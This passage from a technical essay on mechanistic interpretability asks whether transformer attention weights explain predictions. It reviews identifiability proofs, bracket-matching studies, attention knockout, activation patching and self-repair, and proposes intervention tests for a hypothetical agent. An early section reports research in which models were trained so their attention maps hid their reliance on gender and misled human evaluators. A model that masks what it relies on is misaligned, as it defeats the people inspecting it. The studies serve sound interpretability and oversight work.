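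The models used different workarounds. Recurrent models moved information from pronouns to neighbouring words before attention took place. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on pronouns to zero after training, one such model still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases. A model that could not move information between words made the vectors of the forbidden words much longer, so a tiny weight was enough. Norm-based analysis could detect the longer vectors.

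Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students predictions from recurrent models, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With attention that hid the model's reliance on gender, the figure was 0%. The students still found the misleading highlights plausible, rating them 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones.

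These results show that low weight on a room is weak evidence that a model ignored it. They don't suggest that SAT's map is deceptive, since nobody trained SAT to hide anything. SAT's fixed memory leaves fewer ways for a source's influence to be hidden than in a recurrent model, but R2 could still have a large influence through long value vectors or through attention in another layer.

### From one attention layer to many

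Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all worked mainly with recurrent models. Most of the models had one attention layer. Serrano and Smith tested the rest, which had two, and examined only the last layer. The numbers from these studies do not transfer directly to transformers.

Attention weights were a poorer guide when the encoder had already spread information between words. Self-attention does this in every layer, so the problem of mixed inputs does carry over. SAT's fixed memory makes it more like the simple encoders, whose attention weights agreed much better with other measures.

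SAT has several attention layers, which creates a different difficulty. In a model with one attention layer, the prediction depends on the text entirely or mostly through that layer's weighted average. In SAT, changing the weights in layer 3 might leave the answer unchanged because an earlier layer had already supplied R2's location. It might also change where layer 4 attends, an effect that could not be tested in the single-layer experiments.

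The tasks also differ. Many words in a film review support the same judgement, so removing several of them may not change the model's prediction. In Opposite Ballet, only the frames from one room show the right dance. The diabetes result suggests that attention to those frames may matter more than attention to most words in a review.

### When different weights give the same output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) explain mathematically why different attention weights can produce the same output. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. The weights are generally not identifiable when the head attends to more tokens than its value vectors have entries.

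Suppose a head's value vectors have only one entry, and three memories have the values 0, 1 and 2. All of these weights give an output of 1:

| Weight on value 0 | Weight on value 1 | Weight on value 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1 |

Let T be the matrix whose rows are the transformed values f(xⱼ) of n tokens, and let d be the number of entries in a value vector. The output is wT, where w is the row of attention weights. T has rank at most d, so w can change in at least n − d independent directions without changing wT. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes at most one of these directions. Softmax weights are always positive, and a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them positive. Therefore, if n is greater than d + 1, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output.

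With 40 room visits, SAT meets this condition, since each layer assigns 1,280 weights but its two heads together retrieve at most 128 numbers. Even if both heads use the same weights, those weights could change in at least 1,151 independent directions without affecting anything later in the model.

But a researcher can read SAT's weights directly from the model instead of inferring them from its output. For a given input, the model's queries and keys produce exactly one set of weights. Brunner and colleagues prove that other weights would have had the same effect, but this doesn't show that the actual weights had no effect.

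The proof is also less of a problem for a map of rooms than for a map of individual frames. If the value matrices keep the eight place codes linearly independent of each other and separate from the observations and times, the place part of the output determines the total weight on each room. Weight can then move between frames from R2 without changing the output, but moving weight from R2 to R7 would change it.

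#### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention matches the ordinary weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens, the size of a head's value vector, and diverges from them as texts get longer. The large weights on the separator token in the middle layers mostly disappear in effective attention, which fits that token's role as an attention sink.

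Effective attention can be hard to interpret. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). These numbers don't sum to 1, and the third memory ranks above the second even for the set that gives the second 90% of the weight. Effective attention depends only on the output and the values, so it cannot show which of the equivalent patterns the model used.

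*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof leaves out the size of the key vectors. A head computes its scores from queries and keys, and small key vectors limit which weights it can produce, so some of the alternative weights may be impossible. The paper proposes transformer variants with more identifiable weights and reports no loss of performance in text classification.

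#### Tokens lose their identity with depth

Brunner and colleagues also tested how well a token's original word can be identified from its vector in BERT's later layers. In one test, they trained a linear function to recover the word from the vector by picking the nearest match in the same text. It succeeded for 93% of tokens in the last layer.

They also used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each vector. A token's own word typically contributed 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other word was the largest contributor for 30% of tokens. A label can therefore be recoverable even when most of the token's content comes from elsewhere. This could also be true of the memory tokens in Fang and Rajan's agent.

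### Nested brackets

The film review experiments don't establish what a correct solution would look like. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a task whose solution is known. A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The model reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. Any closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

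The textbook method for matching brackets keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. The top of the stack is the next bracket to match. In a transformer, the corresponding attention pattern would put most of the weight on the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had found such patterns, which are easy to interpret, in trained models.

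#### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer transformers. They assume that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth, which is the number of brackets open at that point. This assumption narrows the set of possible solutions, so if many attention patterns work under it, at least as many work without it.

Inserting a matched pair such as "()" earlier in the string does not change which bracket must close next. Now insert the same pair a thousand times. If each pair leaves even a small remainder in the attention output, the remainders add up and drown out the unmatched brackets. The model then loses the information it needs. To be right for strings of any length, the contributions of a matched pair must cancel:

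exp(s_open) v_open + exp(s_close) v_close = 0

Here s is the score that the current token gives each bracket, and v is the bracket's value vector after normalisation has subtracted its mean. The two vectors must point in opposite directions, and taking lengths gives

s_open − s_close = ln(‖v_close‖ / ‖v_open‖)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the attending token, so the difference between the two scores must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. This is the balance condition. Wen and colleagues prove that it is necessary for perfect prediction at every length if no value vector is zero, and that it is sufficient in a model they construct with a large enough MLP.

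The condition restricts how weight is split within a pair but barely restricts the pair's total weight, because raising both scores by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. A matched pair can therefore be bright or dark on an attention map without affecting the answer.

#### Why uniform attention works

Uniform attention satisfies the condition, because all scores are equal and the difference is always zero. The opening and closing brackets then only need equal and opposite value vectors. The following simplified example shows how the second layer could process "[()" with one number for a square bracket at the first level and another for a round bracket at the second:

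| Token | Square, level 1 | Round, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 |
| ( | 0 | 1 |
| ) | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0 |

The round brackets cancel, and the average shows that a square bracket is still open. An MLP can use this to predict that the next closing bracket must be "]". The value vectors and the MLP determine this prediction, while the attention map is uniform.

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate the language at any length. The transformer needs a marker at the start of the string, because otherwise it could not distinguish a string from the same string written twice. The models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform exceeded 99% accuracy.

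Finite training won't reach perfect balance. For models with nearly optimal loss on strings of length N, they prove an approximate version, in which the relative effect of a matched pair is at most a constant divided by N. They also show that examining a single weight matrix is unreliable, since two transformers that compute different functions can have the same matrix.

#### What trained models learned

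These proofs show which solutions exist, but training might still favour the stack-like one. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. The attention patterns varied with the random initialization, and most did not look like a stack.

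The researchers measured the difference between two models by adding up the squared differences between their attention maps for the same 16-bracket string. Across 40 random starts, the average was 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without them. Random attention patterns would give 2.85. The attention maps of models that solved the task equally well therefore differed almost as much as random maps.

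The average fell to 0.24 in models with one particular fixed first layer. Wen and colleagues suggest that the constraint reduces the number of solutions training can reach. SAT's fixed memory is also a constraint, so copies of SAT might resemble each other more than ordinary transformers do, but checking this would require training several copies.

The degree to which a model violated the balance condition was more informative than the appearance of its attention maps. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, models that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate, and a training penalty that reduced the violation improved their accuracy. Measuring the violation requires value vectors as well as attention scores.

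Wen and colleagues leave open the possibility that interpretable patterns sometimes occur. Their results suggest that such patterns can be rare, and that finding one is not enough to establish how the model works. They also say that their findings do not contradict research that traces the full computation of a particular model.

#### Could SAT use uniform attention?

The bracket solution would not work for the opposite room. Each of SAT's memory tokens is a sum, and an average of sums is the sum of the averages. If the agent visited every room equally often, uniform attention would give the query the average observation and the average place code. Both would stay the same if two rooms swapped dancers and dances at the same time steps, so the query could not learn which dance belonged to which room. (Rescaling the tokens before averaging could leave a trace of the pairing.)

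SAT therefore needs selective attention in at least one layer, which makes its attention map more informative than one from bracket matching. But SAT doesn't have to give R7 a high weight. It could average all eight rooms in one layer, average the seven rooms other than R7 in another, and isolate R7's dance by subtracting a suitable multiple of the second average from the first. Training is unlikely to find this method, but because it would work, the task alone does not determine the map.

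### Patterns a model used and patterns a task requires

The dispute remained open in 2024. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support, because the main 2019 arguments rest on experiments. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are wrong. They isolate what they call efficient attention and claim that it gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for a model's output in language tasks that depend on context.

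More recent work has not settled whether attention weights explain a model's answer. In 2025, Eggen and colleagues treated attention as one useful part of an explanation, while Mondal and Jagtap's 2026 review is more cautious. These positions are compatible because the weights can contain useful information about a prediction without explaining it completely or reliably.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that a task requires a certain attention pattern with the claim that a particular trained model used that pattern. A model that succeeds with a different pattern refutes the first claim but has no bearing on the second. For example, the uniform-attention solution proves that matching brackets doesn't require a stack-like pattern, but a model that has one may well depend on it.

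Premise 4 of the opposite-room argument is about what this SAT used, and premise 5 is about what the task requires. A copy of SAT that solved the task differently would therefore not refute premise 4.

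## Testing whether the model uses the chain

According to premise 3 of the opposite-room argument, what the query retrieved from R2 determined where it attended next. According to premise 4, the model's answer depended on both look-ups. If both premises are true, changing the first look-up should change the second look-up and the answer. A researcher can test this with an intervention, which means altering a step inside the trained model and running it again. In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue that attention maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that only interventions can show which patterns drive a model's behaviour.

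### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks chosen attention links to test how the output changes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) used it to study how language models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The model makes its prediction at the last token, which can receive information about Beats Music from the earlier tokens only through attention.

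Geva and colleagues blocked a link by setting its score to minus infinity in every head before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the link gets no weight. They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly.

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject (Beats Music) in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the remaining words in earlier layers lowered that probability by 35% to 45%. Information about which fact is needed therefore seems to reach the last token before the fact itself arrives from the subject.

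Geva and colleagues also checked what the last token's attention retrieved in GPT-2. They translated each layer's attention output into its closest word and counted the sentences in which that word matched the model's answer in at least one layer.

| What the last token could attend to | Sentences in which attention retrieved the answer |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |
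| Only the subject | 31.5% |
| Only itself and the subject's last token | 44.4% |
| Only itself | 32.9% |
| Only the first token of the sentence | 0% |

Removing the subject tests whether a link is necessary, and the rows that begin with "only" test whether a few links are sufficient. When the last token could attend only to itself and to the subject's last token, it reached about two-thirds of the normal rate. A sufficiency test also needs a baseline without the link being tested, because the last token reached 32.9% with attention to itself alone, and the link to the subject added only 11.5 percentage points.

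A knockout in one layer can also miss information that crossed the same link in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies knockouts to models that control robots, includes a version that blocks a link in every layer. Wider windows are better for testing whether a link matters at all, but they give less information about which layers use it. Premise 3 is about a particular layer, so testing it requires both narrow and wide windows.

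#### Before or after the softmax

A researcher can instead set the chosen weight to zero after the softmax. The value zeroing of Mohebbi and colleagues has the same result, and Geva and colleagues describe it as equivalent to their knockout. Value zeroing and knockout both stop information from crossing the link, but they affect the other links differently.

Suppose a query gives three memories weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If a researcher removes the first weight after the softmax, the others stay at 0.1 and the head's output shrinks. If the researcher blocks the first link before the softmax, the other weights rise to 0.5 each, because they must still sum to 1. The query then receives five times as much from each of the other two memories. A change in the answer could come from this extra information or from the missing memory, so both versions are worth running.

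### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, inserts one of the saved vectors, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris". The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so the test picks out the parts of the model that process which landmark is named.

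Opposite Ballet allows an equally clean comparison. Two runs can use the same memory from one episode, with a query about the dancer in R2 in the first run and the dancer in R3 in the second. Only the picture differs between the runs, and the correct answers are the dances in R7 and R6, respectively.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. In noising, the researcher inserts a vector from the R3 question into the run on the R2 question and checks whether the model stops giving the R2 answer, which shows whether the original vector was necessary for that answer. In denoising, the researcher inserts a vector from the R2 question into the run on the R3 question and checks whether the model now gives the R2 answer, which shows whether the inserted vector was sufficient.

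Noising and denoising can give different results. If an answer needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising either one alone doesn't restore it. If A or B is enough by itself, noising either one alone has no effect, but denoising either one restores the answer. SAT would be in the second situation if it had fetched R2's place code in both layer 1 and layer 3. A researcher who noised only layer 3 would then wrongly conclude that the place code had no effect on the answer.

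How much of the model a patch replaces also matters. In SAT, everything specific to the question passes through the query's single vector, so replacing the whole vector after layer 3 must reproduce the R3 run exactly, whichever layer fetched the location. This is useful for checking the code but provides no evidence for premise 3. The patch that can test premise 3 replaces only what layer 3 added to the vector.

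#### Path patching

A patch normally affects every later part of the model that uses the changed vector. Path patching limits the change to one of those parts, the receiver. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a formal way to state and test localization claims, which are claims about where in a network a behaviour comes from.

In SAT, the information layer 3 retrieves becomes part of the query that layer 4 uses to read the memory. It also stays in the residual stream, where the last MLP and the output can use it. Premise 3 concerns only the first route, so a researcher can test it by replacing layer 3's output only in layer 4's query computation.

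Component A may affect the output through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching can tell them apart.

### What can distort the result

#### Unnatural internal states

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting an input before patching. It uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small usually completes with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy the name they attend to. On 500 ordinary sentences, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58.

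When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the right answer became "John", and the heads attended to "John" much as they had attended to "Mary". When they instead added random noise to the second "John", the heads put 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". The noise removed information and also disrupted the heads that use it.

They then restored the value vectors of an earlier group of heads that direct the name movers. The model scored 1.04 after the name swap but only 0.49 after the noise, where 1 is full recovery. A researcher who used only noise would have concluded that the earlier heads mattered about half as much as the name swap indicated.

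Replacing a component's output with zeros raises the same concern, since the model may never have produced zeros there in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zeros are inherently unnatural. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses average outputs for its main tests and zeros only as a check. In SAT, a vector from another question about the same memory is more natural than zeros or an average, because the model produced it while doing the same task.

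#### The wrong replacement

Patching can identify only components that handle information that differs between the two inputs. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed most of the name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every version of the method found all three. A component that appears unimportant may therefore handle information that the replacement did not change.

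The R2 and R3 questions differ in the dancer's appearance as well as location, so layer 3's output in the R3 run may contain both. If inserting that output moves layer 4's attention to R6, the location is probably the cause, but a researcher can make sure by replacing only the place code.

#### The wrong measure

The model gives each possible answer a number called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two logits, such as those for "Mary" and "John". Adding 2 to one of these logits always changes the difference by 2, but it can raise that answer's probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

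Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. After the name swap, the probability of the original answer was already 0.03 on average, so restoring either head could hardly lower it further. Zhang and Nanda found both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability.

The logit difference has its own weakness, because it can rise just because the wrong answer's logit falls. General damage to the model can cause this, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each logit separately. *Back to the Question* (2026) takes a similar precaution with knockouts in a model that reads images, reporting both how many wrong answers a knockout corrects and how many right answers it breaks.

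Patching several layers together can exaggerate an effect. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL, both jointly and one MLP at a time. The largest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the largest sum of individual effects, respectively. Joint patching may therefore show that a group of layers matters even though no single layer has a large effect.

#### Compensation

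When researchers disable part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is removed, another makes up for some of the loss, even in models trained without dropout. Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the lost effect. A component that contributed 10 to a logit would then appear to contribute only 3.

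*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models of several families and sizes compensate when a single head is removed. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between inputs and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Normalisation is one cause, because removing a head's output can shorten the token's vector, and the next normalisation then scales up whatever is left.

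SAT normalises the query before each block, so compensation could happen there too, but only after the blocked look-up. If a researcher blocks a look-up in layer 3, only that layer's MLP and layer 4 can compensate. If the researcher blocks one in layer 1, layers 2 and 3 can still find R2 by the dancer's appearance, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that layer 1 did not contribute to it.

Recording the attention weights during the knockout helps to distinguish compensation from a second copy that was already in place. If layer 2 attends to R2 only after the researcher blocks layer 1, layer 2 is compensating. The researcher can then hold layer 2's attention weights at their normal values and repeat the test.

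These results also vary between models. When Geva and colleagues cancelled the early MLPs in GPT-2, they could read about 88% fewer related words from the subject's vector. Cancelling attention reduced the number by less than 30%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention contributes more to recalling facts than the MLPs do in Qwen-based models.

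### Tests for the opposite room

The tests should cover several hundred episodes that the model answers correctly, with dancers in all eight rooms. In each test, the researcher records the query's layer 4 attention weight on each room and the dance the model names.

If SAT's code follows Cho and colleagues' formula, the minus infinity belongs in the softmax over chunks, because blocking the only token within a chunk would leave the calculation undefined. The block must also cover every frame from R2. Otherwise, the unblocked R2 frames would take over the weight of the blocked ones.

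The code needs its own checks. *Deneb-Vritra* gives three good examples: patching a layer with its own output changed nothing, the attention weights still summed to 1, and the modified program gave the same answers as the original on 48 test items.

#### Block R2 in layer 3

If premise 3 is true, the query's attention to R7 in layer 4 should fall sharply. The invented models from the discussion of composition show how large the effect could be. In model A, layer 3's output added 4 to R7's score, and R7 received a weight of 0.886. We assume that nearly all of layer 3's weight was on R2 and the rest was spread evenly.

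Removing R2's weight after the softmax removes this extra score, and R7's weight falls to the 0.125 calculated earlier. Blocking R2 before the softmax gives each of the other seven rooms a weight of 1/7 in layer 3. Each of those rooms' place codes then raises the score of the opposite room in layer 4. Only R7 gets no increase, because the room opposite it is blocked, so its weight falls to 0.075. In model B, R7 would keep its weight in both versions of the test.

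As a control, the researcher should also block one of the other rooms in layer 3. If this had the same effect as blocking R2, layer 4 would be reacting to the disturbance and not to the loss of R2's location.

#### Replace the place code

The second test is more demanding because it predicts a specific new result. If the query gives R2 a total weight of w in layer 3, the researcher can turn the place part of R2's contribution into R3's by adding

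w (p₃ − p₂) W_V W_O

to layer 3's output, where p₂ and p₃ are the place codes of R2 and R3 and w includes any scaling factors. Everything else that the query retrieved stays the same. Layer 4 should now attend to R6, the room opposite R3, and the model should name the dance in R6.

General damage could make the model miss R7 but would be unlikely to send the query to R6. If the agent visited every room, a researcher can make 56 predictions per episode, since there are eight starting rooms with seven possible replacements each.

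The effect on the answer can be measured by the logit of R6's dance minus the logit of R7's, in episodes where the two dances differ. Suppose this margin is −6 for the ordinary R2 question, 6 for the R3 question and 3 after the replacement. The replacement has then moved the margin (3 + 6)/(6 + 6) = 0.75 of the way from its R2 value to its R3 value. *Deneb-Vritra* uses the same kind of ratio.

#### If an earlier layer had fetched the place

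Together, the two tests can also show whether the query already had R2's place code before layer 3. The table gives the expected attention in layer 4 for three possibilities.

| Intervention | Only layer 3 fetched R2's place | Layer 1 or 2 fetched it, and layer 4 uses nothing from layer 3 | Both fetched it, and either copy is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block R2 in layer 3 | R7 collapses | R7 stays | R7 stays |
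| Block R2 in layers 1 and 2 | R7 stays | R7 collapses | R7 stays |
| Block R2 in layers 1 to 3 | R7 collapses | R7 collapses | R7 collapses |
| Replace R2's place code with R3's in layer 3 | Moves to R6 | R7 stays | Splits between R7 and R6 |

Knocking out single layers would be misleading in the case shown in the last column. If the earlier copy added 4 to R7's score and the replaced copy added 4 to R6's, R6 and R7 would each receive a weight of about 0.47. The equal weights would show that layer 4 uses both copies, although one would be enough.

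Only the first column supports Cho and colleagues' account. In the second, SAT would still use a chain of two look-ups, but the first look-up would have happened before the one shown on the published map. Real results may fall between the columns, so the size of each change matters more than whether it passes a threshold.

#### From the second look-up to the answer

Premise 4 also requires the answer to change. If blocking R2 in layer 3 moves the query's attention away from R7 but the model still names the right dance, the model must have found the dance another way, perhaps from an earlier look-up at R7.

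If the answer changes, the researcher can find out why by blocking R2 in layer 3 again while giving layer 4 the attention weights from the ordinary run. If the right answer returns, R2 mattered because it directed the query to R7. If the answer stays wrong, the right answer also depended on something else from R2.

A sufficiency test can restrict the query's attention to R2 in layer 3, replace the attention outputs of layers 1 and 2 with their averages over many questions, and leave attention in layer 4 unrestricted. If the query then attends to R7 and the model names the right dance, the look-up at R2 was enough to direct the look-up in layer 4. Restricting layer 4 to R7 as well would give R7 all the weight whatever the query contained, so the test wouldn't show whether the model could find the opposite room.

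### A search algorithm reconstructed from perturbed weights

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) intervened in this way on every attention link in a small transformer. Each problem gives the model a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections between numbered points. The model must name the next point on a path from the start to the goal. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right path from the wrong ones.

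Saparov and colleagues used a six-layer model with one attention head per layer, in which every token could attend to every other. Randomly generated graphs usually require only one or two steps of lookahead, and a model trained on them did badly on longer searches. The team therefore also built problems with evenly distributed lookaheads and few useful shortcuts. The model trained on those was nearly perfect on all kinds of held-out problems.

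#### The five steps

To find out how the trained models solved a given problem, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed a graph of the attention links they used:

1. Run the model normally and record its internal vectors, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, change each of the final token's attention weights, first to zero and then to the largest weight in its row, rescaling the row. If either change lowers the logit of the model's answer by more than 0.4, mark the link as important.
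3. Make the same changes in every earlier layer. Mark a link as important if changing it alters one of the important weights in the last layer, or directly lowers the logit of the answer by more than the threshold.
4. For each important link, find out which parts of the input cause it. Replace one point's number with an unused number, or remove one position code, and recompute the query or the key while holding earlier attention weights fixed. If the match between query and key changes enough, the link depends on that part of the input.
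5. Start from the first layer and keep a link only if earlier links could have supplied the information it depends on. Then discard links that have no path to the output.

Steps 3 and 4 address the kind of claim in premise 3. Step 3 tests whether an earlier link affects a later one, and step 4 identifies what information the later link uses. In SAT, the equivalent of step 4 would be to change R2's place code in the memory, let only layer 3 read the changed version, and measure how well layer 4's query still matches R7.

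The method takes a lot of compute, because the number of runs grows with the number of attention weights, problems and input features. A six-layer model with inputs of 128 tokens has 98,304 attention weights. SAT would take much less compute to examine, because with one query token, four layers and eight rooms, it has only 32 links between the query and a room for each question.

#### What they found

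Saparov and colleagues suspected that the models use an algorithm called path-merging, in which each point's token stores the points reachable from it. If the token for point 1 stores that 1 leads to 3, and the token for point 3 stores that 3 leads to 5, the model can copy information from the second token to the first, which then also stores that 1 leads to 5. This happens for all tokens in parallel. As in pointer doubling, the distance covered can double with each layer. The models may also work backwards, storing the points from which each point can be reached.

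The test used 2,000 problems, 100 for each lookahead. A problem counted as explained if, for every point on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that point's token to the final token. Path merging explained almost all of the problems for the trained models. The method did not find path merging in an untrained model, which served as a control, so it does not detect the algorithm in just any set of attention weights.

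The models did not always merge the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues point out that the models did not need to, because they had more layers than the longest problems required. A map of one merge would therefore not reliably show how far the model had searched.

The evidence is limited because the analysis discards links that fit neither path merging nor copying from points reachable from the start or goal. As Saparov and colleagues acknowledge, a model could use other methods alongside the one the analysis tests for. Changing one weight at a time can also miss links that can substitute for each other.

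The algorithm was also hard to learn. When Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starts, fewer of the models learned the task as the graphs got larger. Making the models larger did not solve this, and neither did letting them write out intermediate steps.

#### Attending to everything except the source

Saparov and colleagues found that in some layers a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and that the information came from that one token. They therefore tested the effect of raising attention weights as well as setting them to zero.

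Suppose four tokens have the value vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A query that attends equally to all but the third receives (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33). An MLP can use the zero to identify the third token, even though only that token would appear ignored on an attention map.

A knockout would miss information carried by a zero weight, because setting that weight to zero changes nothing. Raising the third token's weight to match the others produces (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and removes the information. The tests on SAT should therefore include rooms that look dark on the attention map. For each one, the researcher can raise the room's total weight to match the highest in that layer, rescale the rest, and check whether layer 4 still attends to R7.

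## Using several layers and needing several layers

Premise 5 of the opposite-room argument is that no shallower computation would give the right answer. Interventions on the four-layer SAT that Cho and colleagues trained cannot test this premise, because the model may use two layers for a calculation that a one-layer model could also do.

The statement that SAT requires several layers could mean any of three things:

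| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This trained SAT used two look-ups in sequence | Interventions that break or redirect the chain | Interventions that leave the second look-up and the answer unchanged |
| SAT needs at least two layers for this task | Repeated failures to train a one-layer SAT, or a proof about SAT | One successful one-layer SAT |
| The task needs at least two layers in any transformer | A proof | One successful one-layer transformer of any design |

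The number of layers a model needs can depend on its design as well as its task. *Positional Attention* (2024) reports that standard transformers reached almost zero loss on a three-hop task with three layers. Positional transformers, whose attention weights depend only on where tokens are in the sequence, needed more layers to do comparably well.

### Retraining SAT with fewer layers

The direct test is to train SAT on Opposite Ballet with one, two, three and four layers, using at least five random starts for each depth. Removing layers also removes parameters, so a shallower model might fail only because it has fewer parameters. Longer vectors can make up the difference, since the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the vector length. SAT's vectors have 128 entries, so lengths of about 256, 182 and 148 would give models with one, two and three layers roughly as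 many weights as the original.

A researcher should also keep the original vector length of 128 when training the shallower models, because longer vectors can make up for missing layers. Sanford and colleagues found this when they trained models of different depths on the k-hop task, in which a model follows k links in a row. Doubling both the number of heads and the vector length helped about as much as adding a layer, but the wider five-layer model had 3.98 million parameters, compared with 1.21 million for the narrower six-layer model.

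In the narrower models, the two-layer version learned one-hop questions but got at least 10% of tokens wrong on every longer chain. The three-layer version kept its error below 1% for one and two hops. These limits match the ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers that pointer doubling needs. However, some models did better than chance on chains too long for pointer doubling at their depth. Sanford and colleagues suggest this happened because the models' vectors had 128 entries, while the sequences had only 100 tokens, drawn from four symbols. A model could store much of the sequence in one vector and use an MLP for the rest of the computation. SAT might do the same, since its vectors have 128 entries and there are only eight rooms.

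The full comparison for SAT has seven settings: three shallower depths at two vector lengths each, plus the original. Running each setting with five random starts takes 35 training runs. Cho and colleagues report that training on a Room Ballet task took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and their server had eight. The comparison would take them about two and a half days.

A single one-layer SAT that succeeded would refute the claim that SAT needs several layers. Failures are weaker evidence, because training can fail to find a solution that exists. A useful control is to train the same one-layer models to name the pictured dancer's own dance, which takes only one look-up. If they learned that task but consistently failed on the opposite room, the difficulty would probably be in combining two rooms rather than in recognising dancers or dances.

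### A lower bound for one layer

A proof can rule out solutions that training might miss. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that one-layer transformers must be very large to do the ordinary induction task, which is to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. The proof treats the transformer as a way for two people to communicate.

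Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Bob has to name Alice's i-th bit after receiving one message from her. Alice doesn't know i, so her message has to work for every i, which takes at least k bits.

They could use a transformer that solves the induction task. They build a sequence in which Bob's tokens alternate with Alice's bits and a question mark comes last. Bob puts another question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others. If Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is:

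| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | (fixed) |
| Token | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |

The last token is a question mark. The previous question mark is in position 3 and a 0 follows it, so the transformer outputs 0, which is Alice's second bit.

In a one-layer transformer, the last token's query is the same whatever Alice and Bob choose. Every other token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. Alice can therefore work out her tokens' part of the attention output without knowing Bob's tokens. For each head, she sends him the weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of the sum of her exponentiated scores. Bob combines these with the same quantities for his own tokens to get each head's full output, and from those the answer.

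If the transformer has h heads, vectors with m entries and p bits of precision, Alice's message has at most C·hmp bits, where C is a constant. The message needs at least k bits, and the sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so

hmp ≥ k/C = (n − 1)/(2C)

The product hmp must therefore grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. This holds no matter how powerful the MLP after the attention layer is, because Bob can run the MLP himself.

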